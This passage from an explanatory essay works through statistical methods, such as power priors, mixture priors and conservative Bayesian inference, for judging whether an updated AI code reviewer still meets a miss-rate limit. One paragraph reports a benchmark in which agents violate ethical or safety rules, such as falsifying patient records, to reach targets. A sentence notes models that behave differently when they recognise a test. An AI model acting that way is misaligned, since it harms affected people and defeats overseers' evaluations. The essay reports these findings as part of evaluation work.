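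In 2026 several groups measured the errors that newer released language models made and their earlier versions did not. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared the old and new versions in five pairs of small open-weight models on six benchmarks. They ran each question once, with random variation switched off. The table gives some of their results.

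| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Programming (HumanEval) | +6.1 | 12 of 115 (10.4%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

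The losses are largest where the old model was weakest. Mistral 0.2 solved only about a tenth of the MATH problems, and many of those successes may have been fragile. The choice of denominator also matters, since Llama's 29% loss on MMLU-Pro is 9% when measured as a share of all 3,000 questions.

Some of that 9% comes from lucky guesses. If a model guesses correctly and its successor guesses wrongly, the successor appears to have lost knowledge that the earlier model never had. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks one at random, and that guesses before and after the change are independent. With ten options per question, the paper's formula attributes about 5 of Llama's 9 percentage points to guessing. That is probably an overestimate, because related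 versions are likely to share some of their guesses.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each and counted a change only if it exceeded the normal variation between runs. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with clear improvement on 11.0% of questions and clear deterioration on 10.3%. The new version got better at economics, law and psychology and worse at physics. Qwen 3 got better at physics and worse at law, though its total number of deteriorations was no greater than chance could produce. Running each question only once missed 42% of the real changes between the Llama versions, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. A company whose reviewer gives varying answers should run both versions several times on each case. Comparing the old version with itself shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has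 changed.

The study closest to the AI reviewer concerns models that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the instructions fixed, changed only the model and compared its grades with human ones. Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 turned 2.3% of judgements from right to wrong. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini did so for 28%. The paper describes these rates as shares of the older model's correct judgements, but they fit its accuracy figures only as shares of all judgements, so GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right. With a second set of instructions that broke the task into a list of questions, the same change of model improved accuracy. A comparison therefore has to use the exact prompt that the company will run, because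 a result from another customer's set-up may show the opposite effect.

Safety can get worse even when a model becomes more capable. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compares nine pairs of old and new models on the same 40 scenarios, each in two wordings. In every scenario, an agent could reach a performance target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule, for example by falsifying patient records. The share of runs with deliberate violations, as judged by a panel of AI models, rose in four pairs and fell in five. Two of the rises were too large to be sampling noise. The rate went from 40.0% in Grok 4.1 to 62.8% in Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5. The five falls could all be sampling noise, although the violations by three of the newer models were clearly less severe.

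The evidence on further training is more reassuring. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after various kinds of further training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research had suggested. Larger models tended to forget less. Models trained to follow instructions lost some knowledge of culture and facts but improved at mathematics. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) finds that when a model is compressed, about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

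That balance is possible only when there are many wrong answers to repair. The smallest loss that Sheng and Lu measured was 2.6% of right answers. If an update caused the same rate of loss in a reviewer that had caught 998 of 1,000 defects, it would add about 26 new errors and could repair at most 2. Very reliable systems probably lose a smaller share, and most of the models tested were far weaker than a good reviewer, but a better old record still leaves fewer errors to repair and so less chance to offset new ones.

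On multiple-choice questions, the old model's confidence gives some indication of where the new model will make new errors. Sheng and Lu found that on MMLU-Pro, the old model was less confident in an answer the new model lost than in one it retained 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval's programming tasks, the range was 44% to 64%, where 50% is chance. Sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three cases they report, because the old model also got some of those requests wrong.

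### Test cases the developer has already used

These comparisons all assume that the developer did not use the test cases to build the new version. But the old version's 20 misses are obvious training material. If the developer trained on them, the 15 repairs may show only that the new version learned those particular cases, and it may still miss similar defects elsewhere. An assessor who gives no credit for the repairs would put the new miss rate at 2.0% + 1.0% = 3.0%, twice the measured figure.

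Even 3.0% could be too low if all 1,000 cases leaked into training, because the new version may have memorised defects it would otherwise have missed. New errors on leaked cases are still informative, since the new version failed despite being trained on the answers. A leaked test can therefore still justify rejecting an update, but it is weak evidence for approving one.

A developer can also make a test less informative by reusing it, even without training on it. Suppose a team builds 20 candidate updates that would each miss 2% of defects in the long run, and releases the one that does best on the company's 1,000 cases. If the candidates' errors are independent, the winner will typically miss only about 12, and its apparent advantage over the old version, which missed 20, is entirely due to selection. Balachandran lists exhaustion through repeated use as one of the main weaknesses of fixed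 test suites, and the problem grows when the same suite is used for a long series of updates.

The comparison also depends on how the company found its defects. If it knows about most of them because the old version flagged them, the new version has almost no misses to correct and can only look worse. The new version can only look better if the company learned of the defects from failures in use, after the old version had passed them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of cases, including previously observed failures, whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. That is a sensible way to stop old failures from returning, but it would distort the estimate of the change in miss rate.

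The usual way to keep a developer from fitting the new version to the test is to withhold some cases. Suppose the old version missed 20 defects that the developer saw and 20 that were withheld. If the new version catches 15 of the first group but only 3 of the second, most of the apparent improvement came from learning the test. This method requires many cases, because a reviewer that misses 2% of defects must be tested on about 1,000 withheld defects to produce 20 misses. Withholding cases also doesn't help when a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it.

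Defects in code written after the new version's training ended cannot have been in its training data. They are the cleanest evidence available, but they accumulate slowly, and in the meantime the company has to decide how far to rely on the older results.

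## Counting old results at a discount

If the company cannot rely on a rerun, because nobody kept the old inputs or because the developer trained on them, it has to decide how to combine the old version's 2 misses in 1,000 cases with the new version's 0 in 100 fresh ones. The new version passes before anyone tests it if the old record gets full credit, but is 198 cases short if the old record gets none. Medical statisticians have worked for decades on how to give partial credit, because they also often have a large old study and a small new one.

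A clinical trial usually compares patients on a new treatment with a control group that receives a placebo or the standard treatment. Earlier trials have often studied the same control treatment, and statisticians can use those results to inform the current trial's estimate, a practice they call borrowing. Viele, Berry and colleagues (2014) explain in *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials* that borrowing frees more of a trial's resources for the new treatment. It also helps when a disease is rare, or when doctors are reluctant to give many patients a placebo.

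One trial of the drug secukinumab had only six placebo patients. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) describes how the researchers drew on 179 placebo patients from eight earlier trials. They summarised that evidence as a Beta(11, 32) distribution, which carries about as much information as 43 patients, so each earlier patient counted for roughly a quarter of a new one. One of the six new patients responded, the most likely result under that distribution.

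Regulators have accepted borrowing in major approvals. In 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Rebyota, which prevents a recurring gut infection. According to the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the main analysis of Rebyota's final trial formally included data from an earlier trial.

In both examples the treatment stayed the same, and only the patients and circumstances changed. An update to the AI reviewer changes the thing being tested, which is a reason to discount its old record more steeply than a statistician would discount old placebo results.

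### The power prior

A standard way to discount old data is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed for a broad class of statistical models. Let L(p) be the likelihood of the old results, meaning their probability if the miss rate is p. Let π₀(p) be the prior from before any data, here the uniform one. The power prior raises the old likelihood to a discount weight w between 0 and 1:

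prior for the new version ∝ L(p)ʷ · π₀(p).

When the record is a count of misses, raising the likelihood to the power w multiplies the numbers of misses and clean cases by w. With a weight of 0.5, the old record of 2 misses in 1,000 counts as 1 miss in 500. In general, the prior for the new version is Beta(1 + 2w, 1 + 998w), and the new version's own 100 clean cases update it to Beta(1 + 2w, 101 + 998w).

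| Discount weight | Old record counts as | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Probability that the miss rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 2.9% | 64% |
| 0.31 | 0.62 misses in 310 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1 miss in 500 | 0.79% | 98% |
| 1 | 2 misses in 1,000 | 0.57% | 99.9% |

The smallest weight that meets the company's requirement is about 0.31. If the new version had missed one of its 100 cases, the company would have needed a weight of about 0.54.

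Discounting the old results also means that poor new results can still stop a release. After three misses in 100 new tests, the probability that the miss rate is below 1% is 96% if the old results count in full, but about 46% if they have a weight of 0.31.

### What a weight of 0.31 assumes

The company can't choose 0.31 just because it is the lowest value that passes. It needs a reason that would hold whatever the result, and could find one by checking how much an update usually changes the miss rate.

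Two uncertainties separate the old record from the new version's true miss rate. The old record is a sample, so it estimates the old version's rate with some variance s². The update then shifts the rate by an unknown amount, with variance v. If the two are independent, the total variance is s² + v. A power prior with weight w widens the old estimate's variance from s² to s²/w, and setting the two expressions equal gives

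w = s² / (s² + v).

This is a version of a result that *ANPP* (2024) credits to Chen and Ibrahim, who used the variation between studies to derive a guide value for the weight. It makes sense to use logarithms for miss rates, so that doubling and halving count as equal changes. On that scale s² is roughly 1 divided by the number of misses, here 1/2. The approximation is crude with only two misses, but it shows what each weight means in practice. The table below gives a factor for each weight, and about two thirds of updates change the miss rate by less than that factor, up or down.

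| Typical effect of an update on the miss rate | Discount weight | Old record is worth | Probability that the miss rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 cases | 99.9% |
| Doubles or halves it | 0.51 | 510 cases | 98% |
| Changes it threefold | 0.29 | 290 cases | 94.6% |
| Changes it tenfold | 0.09 | 90 cases | 80% |

To justify a weight of 0.31, the company must therefore believe that a typical update changes the miss rate by slightly less than a factor of three. It could check this if it had measured several earlier updates. Otherwise it has to rely on published comparisons, which are discouraging for retrained models. The smallest loss Sheng and Lu measured was 2.6% of right answers. If an update lost even that share and repaired none of the old misses, a 0.2% miss rate would rise to about 2.8%, fourteen times as high. That probably overstates the danger for a good reviewer,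 but it doesn't support a threefold limit. Such a limit would be much easier to defend for a change outside the model's weights, such as a new file parser.

The formula also limits how much a long record can count. Suppose the old version had handled ten times as many defective cases and missed them at the same rate, 20 in 10,000. The sampling variance would fall from 1/2 to 1/20, but the update would be just as unpredictable, so the weight would drop from 0.31 to about 0.04. The old record would count as roughly 430 cases instead of 310. Even an endless record would never count as more than about 450, because once the record is long enough, nearly all the doubt comes from the update.

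The FDA lists factors that affect how relevant old data are, including the data's age and differences in the patients, in how researchers measured the outcome and in the standard of care. Most have a counterpart for the reviewer. For example, the old cases may come from different programming languages, or the company may have changed its definition of a defect. Each difference adds variance to v and so lowers the weight. The agency also wants drug makers to show that they did not pick the most favourable earlier studies. An AI company would be doing the same if it counted only the old version's best quarter.

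### Estimating the weight from the results

Many statisticians would rather let the data decide. The normalised power prior treats the weight as a second unknown, with a prior π(w) of its own:

joint prior for p and w = [L(p)ʷ · π₀(p) / c(w)] · π(w).

Here c(w) is the number that makes the bracketed part a proper probability distribution for each w. The new results then update both unknowns, raising the probability of weights that made those results likely and lowering that of the others.

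In the running example, the new version's clean record has a probability of only 1% at a weight of 0, because the uniform prior treats every miss rate as equally plausible. The probability is 44% at a weight of 0.1, 69% at 0.5 and 75% at 1. If all weights start out equally likely, the 100 cases raise the average weight only from 0.50 to 0.55. The reviewer would then pass the new version, with a 96% probability that its miss rate is below 1%, but mainly because of the starting assumption about the weight.

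In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) examined two trials of the drug fidaxomicin in which almost the same share of patients had the outcome of interest, 70.9% of 302 and 71.5% of 270. Despite this agreement, the distribution of the weight given to the older trial hardly moved from the uniform one it started with. They proved that even if the results matched perfectly and the new trial grew without limit, the average weight would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6.

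This is because the weight describes how much one data set differs from another, and two data sets provide only one comparison. Testing more patients makes that comparison more precise but doesn't add a second one. Likewise, a thousand more cases from the new reviewer would provide a lot of information about this update but very little about how much updates vary.

Disagreement has a much stronger effect on the weight. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) proved that if the old and new results differ by any fixed amount, however small, the weight falls towards zero as both data sets grow. They suggest choosing π(w) by first stating the largest difference the analyst would tolerate. This makes the method more useful, but it again relies on the analyst's judgement, which estimating the weight was supposed to avoid.

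Another approach, empirical Bayes, uses the single weight that best fits the new results. After 0 misses in 100 cases, that weight is 1, so every old case counts in full. One miss would cut the weight to about 0.15 and reduce the probability of meeting the limit from 99.9% to about 63%. A release decision shouldn't depend so heavily on one case, especially when the old version would have missed at least one of 100 defects about 18% of the time.

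### Models of how far the versions differ

The commensurate prior models the difference between the two versions directly. It works with the log-odds of a miss, log(p/(1 − p)), which for rare misses is almost the same as the logarithm of the miss rate:

log-odds for the new version ~ Normal(log-odds for the old version, 1/τ).

A large τ keeps the two rates close together, and a small τ lets them differ more. The analyst gives τ a prior, and conflicting results shift its distribution towards small values, which reduces the borrowing. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) point out in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that, with only one earlier data set, this is much the same model as the power prior in different notation. It therefore has the same difficulty, because one pair of versions provides little information about τ.

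Records from several earlier versions help more. The meta-analytic-predictive prior assumes that the log-odds θ₁, θ₂, …, θₖ in k earlier studies, and θₖ₊₁ in the new one, all come from a common distribution:

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, σ²).

The analyst estimates μ and σ from the earlier studies and uses them to predict θₖ₊₁. The more scattered the earlier results, the less precise the prediction. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes software for the calculation. The secukinumab researchers used this method to count 179 earlier patients as the equivalent of 43.

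For an AI company this is the most natural way to learn how much its updates vary, but it requires the versions to be exchangeable. The FDA explains the condition by imagining that someone reveals the results without their labels. The results are exchangeable if they don't help anyone guess which label belongs to which result. A series of versions that improves steadily fails this test, because the lowest miss rate probably belongs to the latest version. A series of small adjustments followed by a switch to an entirely different model also fails. The company would have to model the trend or the switch separately.

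A meta-analytic-predictive prior doesn't weaken when the new data contradict it. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* supposes that four of the six placebo patients had responded instead of one. The posterior mean would have been 31% (95% interval 19% to 44%), even though 67% of those patients had responded.

The robust mixture prior addresses this by adding a second, vague component. For the AI reviewer it could be

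prior = ω · Beta(3, 999) + (1 − ω) · Beta(1, 1),

where the first component gives the old record full credit and the second gives it none. The FDA interprets ω as the probability that the old data apply. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) likewise reads the weight on the vague component as the analyst's degree of scepticism. When the new results arrive, the first component's share changes to

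ω′ = ω · m₁ / (ω · m₁ + (1 − ω) · m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities of those results under the first and second components.

In the secukinumab example, the probability of four responders in six patients was 4.3% under the old data and 14.3% under a uniform prior. If each component started with a weight of 50%, the old data's weight would fall to 23%, and the average estimate would rise from 31% to about 55%. The old trials would still influence the estimate, but they would no longer outweigh the new patients' results.

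### Rare failures reveal little conflict

Each of these adaptive methods borrows less when the new results look different from the old ones, so it protects the company only if a worse reviewer produces visibly worse results. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of checking 100 defective cases without a miss, and one with a true miss rate of 2% still has a 13% chance. A clean record is therefore only about six times as likely from the good reviewer as from the bad one. The table shows how the methods would respond to different numbers of misses, starting from equal probability for all weights or equal weight on both components.

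| Misses in 100 new cases | Average weight, normalised power prior | Best-fitting weight, empirical Bayes | Old record's share, robust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 36% |

Two misses in 100 is ten times the old rate, yet this result raises the old record's share of the robust mixture from 50% to 79%. This happens because the vague component is a uniform prior, under which the expected miss rate is 50%. It predicts any low number of misses badly, so the old record looks good by comparison. After no misses, the effect is so strong that the reviewer would pass even if the company had initially given the old record only an 8% chance of applying.

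The decision changes if the second component is more realistic. Suppose it is Beta(1, 49), whose average miss rate of 2% represents a bad update rather than a useless reviewer. After 0 misses in 100, the old record's share rises from 50% to only 70%, and the probability that the miss rate is below 1% is 93%, just short of the requirement. The company would have to defend its choice of second component as carefully as a fixed discount weight.

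Drug trials usually measure more common events, which makes conflict between old and new results easier to see. In an example from Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 12 of 40 adults responded to a drug, which is then tested on 40 children. Empirical Bayes gives the adult data full weight if between 9 and 16 children respond, and discounts them outside that range. If the children's response rate were 60%, double the adults' 30%, about 24 would respond, so the method would almost certainly discount the adult data.

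The company could run more cases, until a worse reviewer would be unlikely to get through them all without a miss. If the true miss rate is 2%, the chance of no misses falls below 5% after 149 cases. If the rate is 1%, it takes 299 cases, which is also the number the classical method requires with no old record. So a company that runs enough cases to protect itself well against a reviewer at the limit hardly needs to borrow from the old record.

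### The price in false approvals

A test's false positive rate, or type I error rate, is the chance that it approves something that should fail. Its power is the chance that it approves something that should pass. Borrowing from old results seems like it should increase power without raising the false positive rate, especially if the method stops borrowing when the old and new results conflict.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that, in many common designs, a test that borrows old results cannot have more power than the best test with the same false positive rate that ignores them. The old results are already fixed when the new trial begins, so any borrowing method, however elaborate, amounts to a list of new results that lead to approval. For the reviewer, that list is defined by the largest number of misses allowed in 100 cases, which borrowing can raise or lower. But in these designs,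 statisticians already know which list gives the highest power for any false positive rate, and that list doesn't depend on old data.

In their example, the drug is uninteresting if only 20% of children respond. Without the adult data, researchers need at least 13 of the 40 children to respond, and the false positive rate is 4.3%. Counting the adults at half weight lowers the threshold to 12 and raises the false positive rate to 8.8%. Empirical Bayes lowers the threshold to 11 and raises the rate to about 16%. The researchers could bring the threshold back to 13 by requiring a higher posterior probability, but they would then have the same test they started with.

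The reviewer faces the same trade on a larger scale.

| Rule | Most misses allowed in 100 | Passes if true rate is 0.2% | Passes if true rate is 1% | Passes if true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | Cannot pass | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Discount weight of 0.31 | 0 | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| Robust mixture, equal weights, uniform second component | 1 | 98% | 74% | 40% |
| Full credit | 3 | Almost 100% | 98% | 86% |

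A reviewer exactly at the 1% limit has a 37% chance of a clean record in 100 cases, so no sensible rule can approve a reviewer on 100 cases and keep the false positive rate at 5%. In the table, every weight from 0.31 to about 0.53 leads the company to approve after no misses and refuse after one, so it needn't settle the weight very precisely.

Borrowing also biases the estimate. If the new version misses 2% of defects, it will miss 2 of its 100 cases on average. The posterior mean would then be about 0.9% if the old results are given a weight of 0.31, and 0.45% if they are given full credit. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) summarises clinical trial simulations by Viele and colleagues, who found that borrowing brought smaller errors, more power and even fewer false positives when the old and new data agreed, but losses when they did not.

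The impossibility result has limits. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) discusses trials that test one drug on several diseases at once. In these trials, no single test is best against every possible pattern of effects, so borrowing between diseases can increase power for the patterns that matter most. A company testing its reviewer on ten programming languages might similarly benefit from using the new version's results in one language to inform its estimates for the others. However, this would not use the old version's record.

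Statisticians also disagree about whether strict control of false positives is the right goal. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (2025) looks for a defensible way to relax it, though the worst-case false positive rate can still reach 100%. Friede and Röver (2026) object in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"* that error rates under fixed conditions may not reflect the purpose of a Bayesian analysis. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues themselves do not want to discourage borrowing. They think the main question is whether the old information deserves trust, since each trial has only one true state of affairs.

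An alternative measure is the share of approved updates that turn out to be bad. Suppose nine updates in ten leave the miss rate at 0.2% and the tenth raises it to 2%. With a weight of 0.31, about 1.8% of approved updates would be bad, which is within the company's 5% allowance. With full credit, the share would be 8.7%. But if half of all updates were bad, the share would be 14% even with the 0.31 weight. This measure is closer to what the company wants to know, but it depends on how often updates go wrong, which cannot be estimated from 100 tests of one update.

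### What drug regulators accept

In its draft guidance of January 2026, the FDA largely sides with the critics of strict error control, at least for trials that borrow outside data. A drug maker and the agency can agree that a trial need not keep to the usual false positive rate of 2.5%. They would then set a minimum posterior probability of benefit and examine how often the design would lead to correct decisions. The FDA advises against using the false positive rate to measure how much a trial borrows, because calculating that rate assumes the drug has no effect, which contradicts a prior that assumes it has one.

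In return, the FDA asks the drug maker to fix the prior before the trial, explain why the old data are relevant, and disclose any evidence that counts against them. The drug maker must also state how many patients' worth of data the prior represents and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. The FDA describes both fixed and adaptive discounting but requires neither. It notes that adaptive methods give some protection when the old and new data conflict, but have more settings to choose.

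The draft also describes a problem very like the company's. If researchers give adult results full weight in a children's trial, the adult evidence alone would meet the usual criteria for success, as the old reviewer's record does, and would often outweigh the children's own results. The FDA therefore suggests keeping the prior centred on the adult result but making it wider.

RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that companies and other commenters broadly supported the draft but asked for clarifications and more examples. The draft covers drugs and biological products but not medical devices, which include much medical AI. Under the FDA's older guidance on devices, it may be appropriate to control false positives less strictly when a trial uses prior information.

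European regulators have not yet settled their position. In its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), the European Medicines Agency asks how to deal with the loss of control over false positives and what other measures might be acceptable. The agency plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028. EFSPI (2026), a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, reports in its notes of a May 2026 meeting that false positives remain an important concern in confirmatory trials.

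The EMA is considering several checks, including a "tipping point" analysis, which finds the prior at which the decision would change. For the AI reviewer, the tipping point is a weight of 0.31. A company that followed the drug regulators' approach would write down its weight, and the evidence for it, before running the 100 new cases. If it chose 0.5 because few of its last ten updates had more than doubled the miss rate, an outsider could check that claim. If it had no earlier updates, the outsider would have good reason to ask for the other 198 cases.

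## Reasoning from the belief that the new version is no worse

To choose a discount weight, a company has to estimate how far its updates usually move the miss rate, up or down. Its engineers may find it easier to defend the simpler belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. Regulators already use this idea. French railway law requires changes to leave a system "globally at least equivalent" in safety, and US medical device makers can bring a product to market by showing it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

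Littlewood and colleagues found that nobody had put such beliefs into mathematical form or worked out what follows from them. They define an improvement claim as a probability

c = P(new failure probability ≤ old failure probability).

Before testing the new version, the assessor states c, the probability that it is no worse than the earlier one. If c is 0.9, there is a 10% chance that the new version is worse, and c does not indicate how much worse.

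### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

Calculating a posterior requires a joint prior, which gives a probability to every combination of old and new failure rates. An improvement claim does not fully specify a joint prior, and few assessors could defend one in full. In 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem for single systems. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000". Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives after the test results.

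The possible pairs of failure probabilities for two versions form a square, with the old version's probability along the bottom and the new version's up the side, each running from 0 to 1. The versions are equally good on the diagonal, and the new one is better below it. A prior spreads a total probability of 1 over the square, and under the improvement claim a share c of it lies on or below the diagonal.

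The assessor also needs a belief about the old version. Suppose its record suggests, with remaining doubt a, that its failure probability is at most p. If p is 0.001 and a is 0.01, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version's chance of failing on a given run is at most 1 in 1,000.

In the favourable case, the old rate is at most p and the new rate is no higher than the old, so the new rate is at most p too. The assessor believes with probability c that the new version is no worse. At worst, the whole doubt a about the old version falls within that share, which leaves the favourable case with a probability of c − a. In every other case, the new version might fail every time. As long as c is larger than a, its expected failure probability is therefore at most

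(c − a) · p + (1 − c + a) · 1 = 1 − (c − a)(1 − p).

With c = 0.9 this comes to about 0.11, over a hundred times the limit that the old version almost certainly meets. Even if the assessor were certain that the new version is no worse, the figure would only fall to about 0.011, because the assessor still has a 1% doubt about the old version and has set no limit on how bad that version might be.

Few people would expect an update to make a working system fail every time, and a few tests are enough to rule that out. The table gives the worst-case expected failure probability after the new version has completed some runs without failure.

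| Failure-free runs of the new version | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the most damaging failure rate for the unfavourable cases is about 0.002. A version with a much higher rate would probably have failed during the tests, and one with a lower rate would do less harm.

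Further testing cannot bring the figure below p, which is 0.001 here. The beliefs that the old rate is at most 0.001 and that the new version is no worse are both true if each version's rate is exactly 0.001. A sufficiently cautious assessor can therefore hold that the new rate is exactly 0.001 and attribute any run of successes to luck.

### Getting below the floor

The assessor can remove this floor by stating some probability that the old version has no faults. Engineers sometimes make that claim for nuclear protection software, which can be simple enough to verify thoroughly. If the old version is fault-free with probability θ and the new one is no worse with probability c, both are fault-free with probability at least θ + c − 1. For θ = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this lower bound is 40%.

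Each passed test makes it more likely that the new version is fault-free, because a version with faults might have failed. In this example the worst-case failure probability falls to 0.000037 after 10,000 runs, and it keeps falling towards zero with more testing. If θ is 0.95, the probability is about 0.000006 after the same number of runs.

The AI reviewer can't benefit from this, because it has already missed two defects. It is also hard to see what evidence could show that a language model never makes a certain kind of mistake. The company can instead use a full distribution for the old miss rate, such as the posterior Beta(3, 999) from its record of 2 misses in 1,000. The floor is then the value that the old miss rate falls below with probability 1 − c. If c is 0.9, the floor is about 0.11%, roughly half the miss rate in the old record.

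### Why the old posterior is an optimistic prior

Suppose the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, and has a complete distribution for the old version's failure rate. Using that distribution as the new version's prior gives no credit for improvement, so it is the worst case before testing. Once the new version passes its tests, this prior becomes too optimistic, and Littlewood and colleagues calculate by how much.

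In one of their examples, the old version's distribution is Beta(0.9, 900), which has a mean of about 1 failure in 1,000 runs. The table compares their worst-case results with the ordinary beta-binomial update.

| Failure-free runs of the new version | Worst case | Old distribution as prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00047 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.000138 | 0.000083 | 1.7 |
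| 100,000 | 0.0000263 | 0.0000089 | 2.9 |

The difference in the last row comes from failure rates above about 3.6 in 100,000. The old distribution gives these rates a total probability of about 95%, but most of them are so high that 100,000 tests would almost certainly produce a failure. If the new version has the same distribution, seeing no failures in those tests reduces the total to about 2%.

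Suppose the developer improved the system only if its failure rate was above 3.6 in 100,000, and then only enough to bring the rate down to that level. The new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old rate was, so this fits the assessor's belief. But a system with a rate of 3.6 in 100,000 has a 2.7% chance of passing all 100,000 tests, far higher than for most of the systems it replaced. If the new version passes them all, the assessor has to give a probability of about 64% to its having that rate.

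The error is serious only when the tests of the new version greatly outnumber the evidence behind the old distribution. The AI reviewer has 100 new cases and 1,000 old ones, and both methods give it an expected miss rate of about 0.27%. The chance that the reviewer got worse is a much bigger risk to the company than this error.

### How sure the company must be about its reviewer

The company's requirement concerns a different quantity, the probability that the miss rate is below 1%, so the worst prior is different too. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used the worst prior for an expected failure rate to calculate confidence that the rate is below a limit, and then did the reverse. Both answers were too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference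 Problems*, also stress that a prior is only conservative for a particular claim, set of beliefs and set of observations. They add that the worst prior is a cautious way to interpret an assessor's partly specified beliefs, not a description of what the assessor believes.

For the company's requirement, the worst new version has a miss rate just above 1%, which breaks the limit but still gives it a 37% chance of catching 100 defects in a row. Suppose the company takes Beta(3, 999) as its belief about the old version's miss rate and then states c. In the worst case, every reviewer that has become worse misses just over 1% of defects, and every other reviewer that meets the limit is exactly as good as the old one. The table shows how many new cases without a miss would then give 95% confidence.

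| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New cases needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | None |
| 0.9 | About 110 |
| 0.8 | About 230 |
| 0.7 | About 320 |
| 0.5 | About 480 |
| No old record, uniform prior | 298 |

With the 100 clean cases it already has, the company needs c, its confidence that the update did no harm, to be at least 0.91. A discount weight of 0.31 just meets the same requirement. Littlewood and colleagues recommend such comparisons as a check on more optimistic methods. If the company finds it hard to defend 91% confidence, it should re-examine its reasons for accepting the discount weight.

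When c is below about 0.73, the worst-case method requires more cases than starting again from the uniform prior. This is partly because the uniform prior spreads probability over all miss rates, including many that 100 clean cases would rule out, while the worst prior puts all the doubt just above the limit.

Zhao and colleagues found the same effect for an autonomous car. The developer wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, who have about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The developer was already 90% sure that the car's first version was a hundred times safer than that, so the first version needed 69 million miles without a fatality. If the developer is certain that the next version is no less safe, those miles count in full and the next version needs no more. If the developer is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more miles, and if 80% sure, 170 million.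 The last figure is higher than the first version's 69 million because the developer had a strong belief about the first version's safety, but has only a weaker belief about how the two versions compare. Zhao and colleagues think it may be unwise to discard the old evidence, but suggest also calculating the answer without it.

All these figures also assume that the test cases are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because long runs without failure are more likely when failures cluster. In their model, a failure can raise or lower the chance of failure on the next run. Suppose a reviewer misses 2% of defects overall, but after each miss has a 50% chance of missing the next one too. It would catch 100 in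 a row about 36% of the time, compared with 13% if its misses were independent. Misses could easily cluster like this if the cases come from a few projects with similar defects. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, accept independence when a model starts each task in a fresh session, but reject it for long contexts and for agents whose memory or tools connect one task to the next.

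### Six grounds for claiming an improvement

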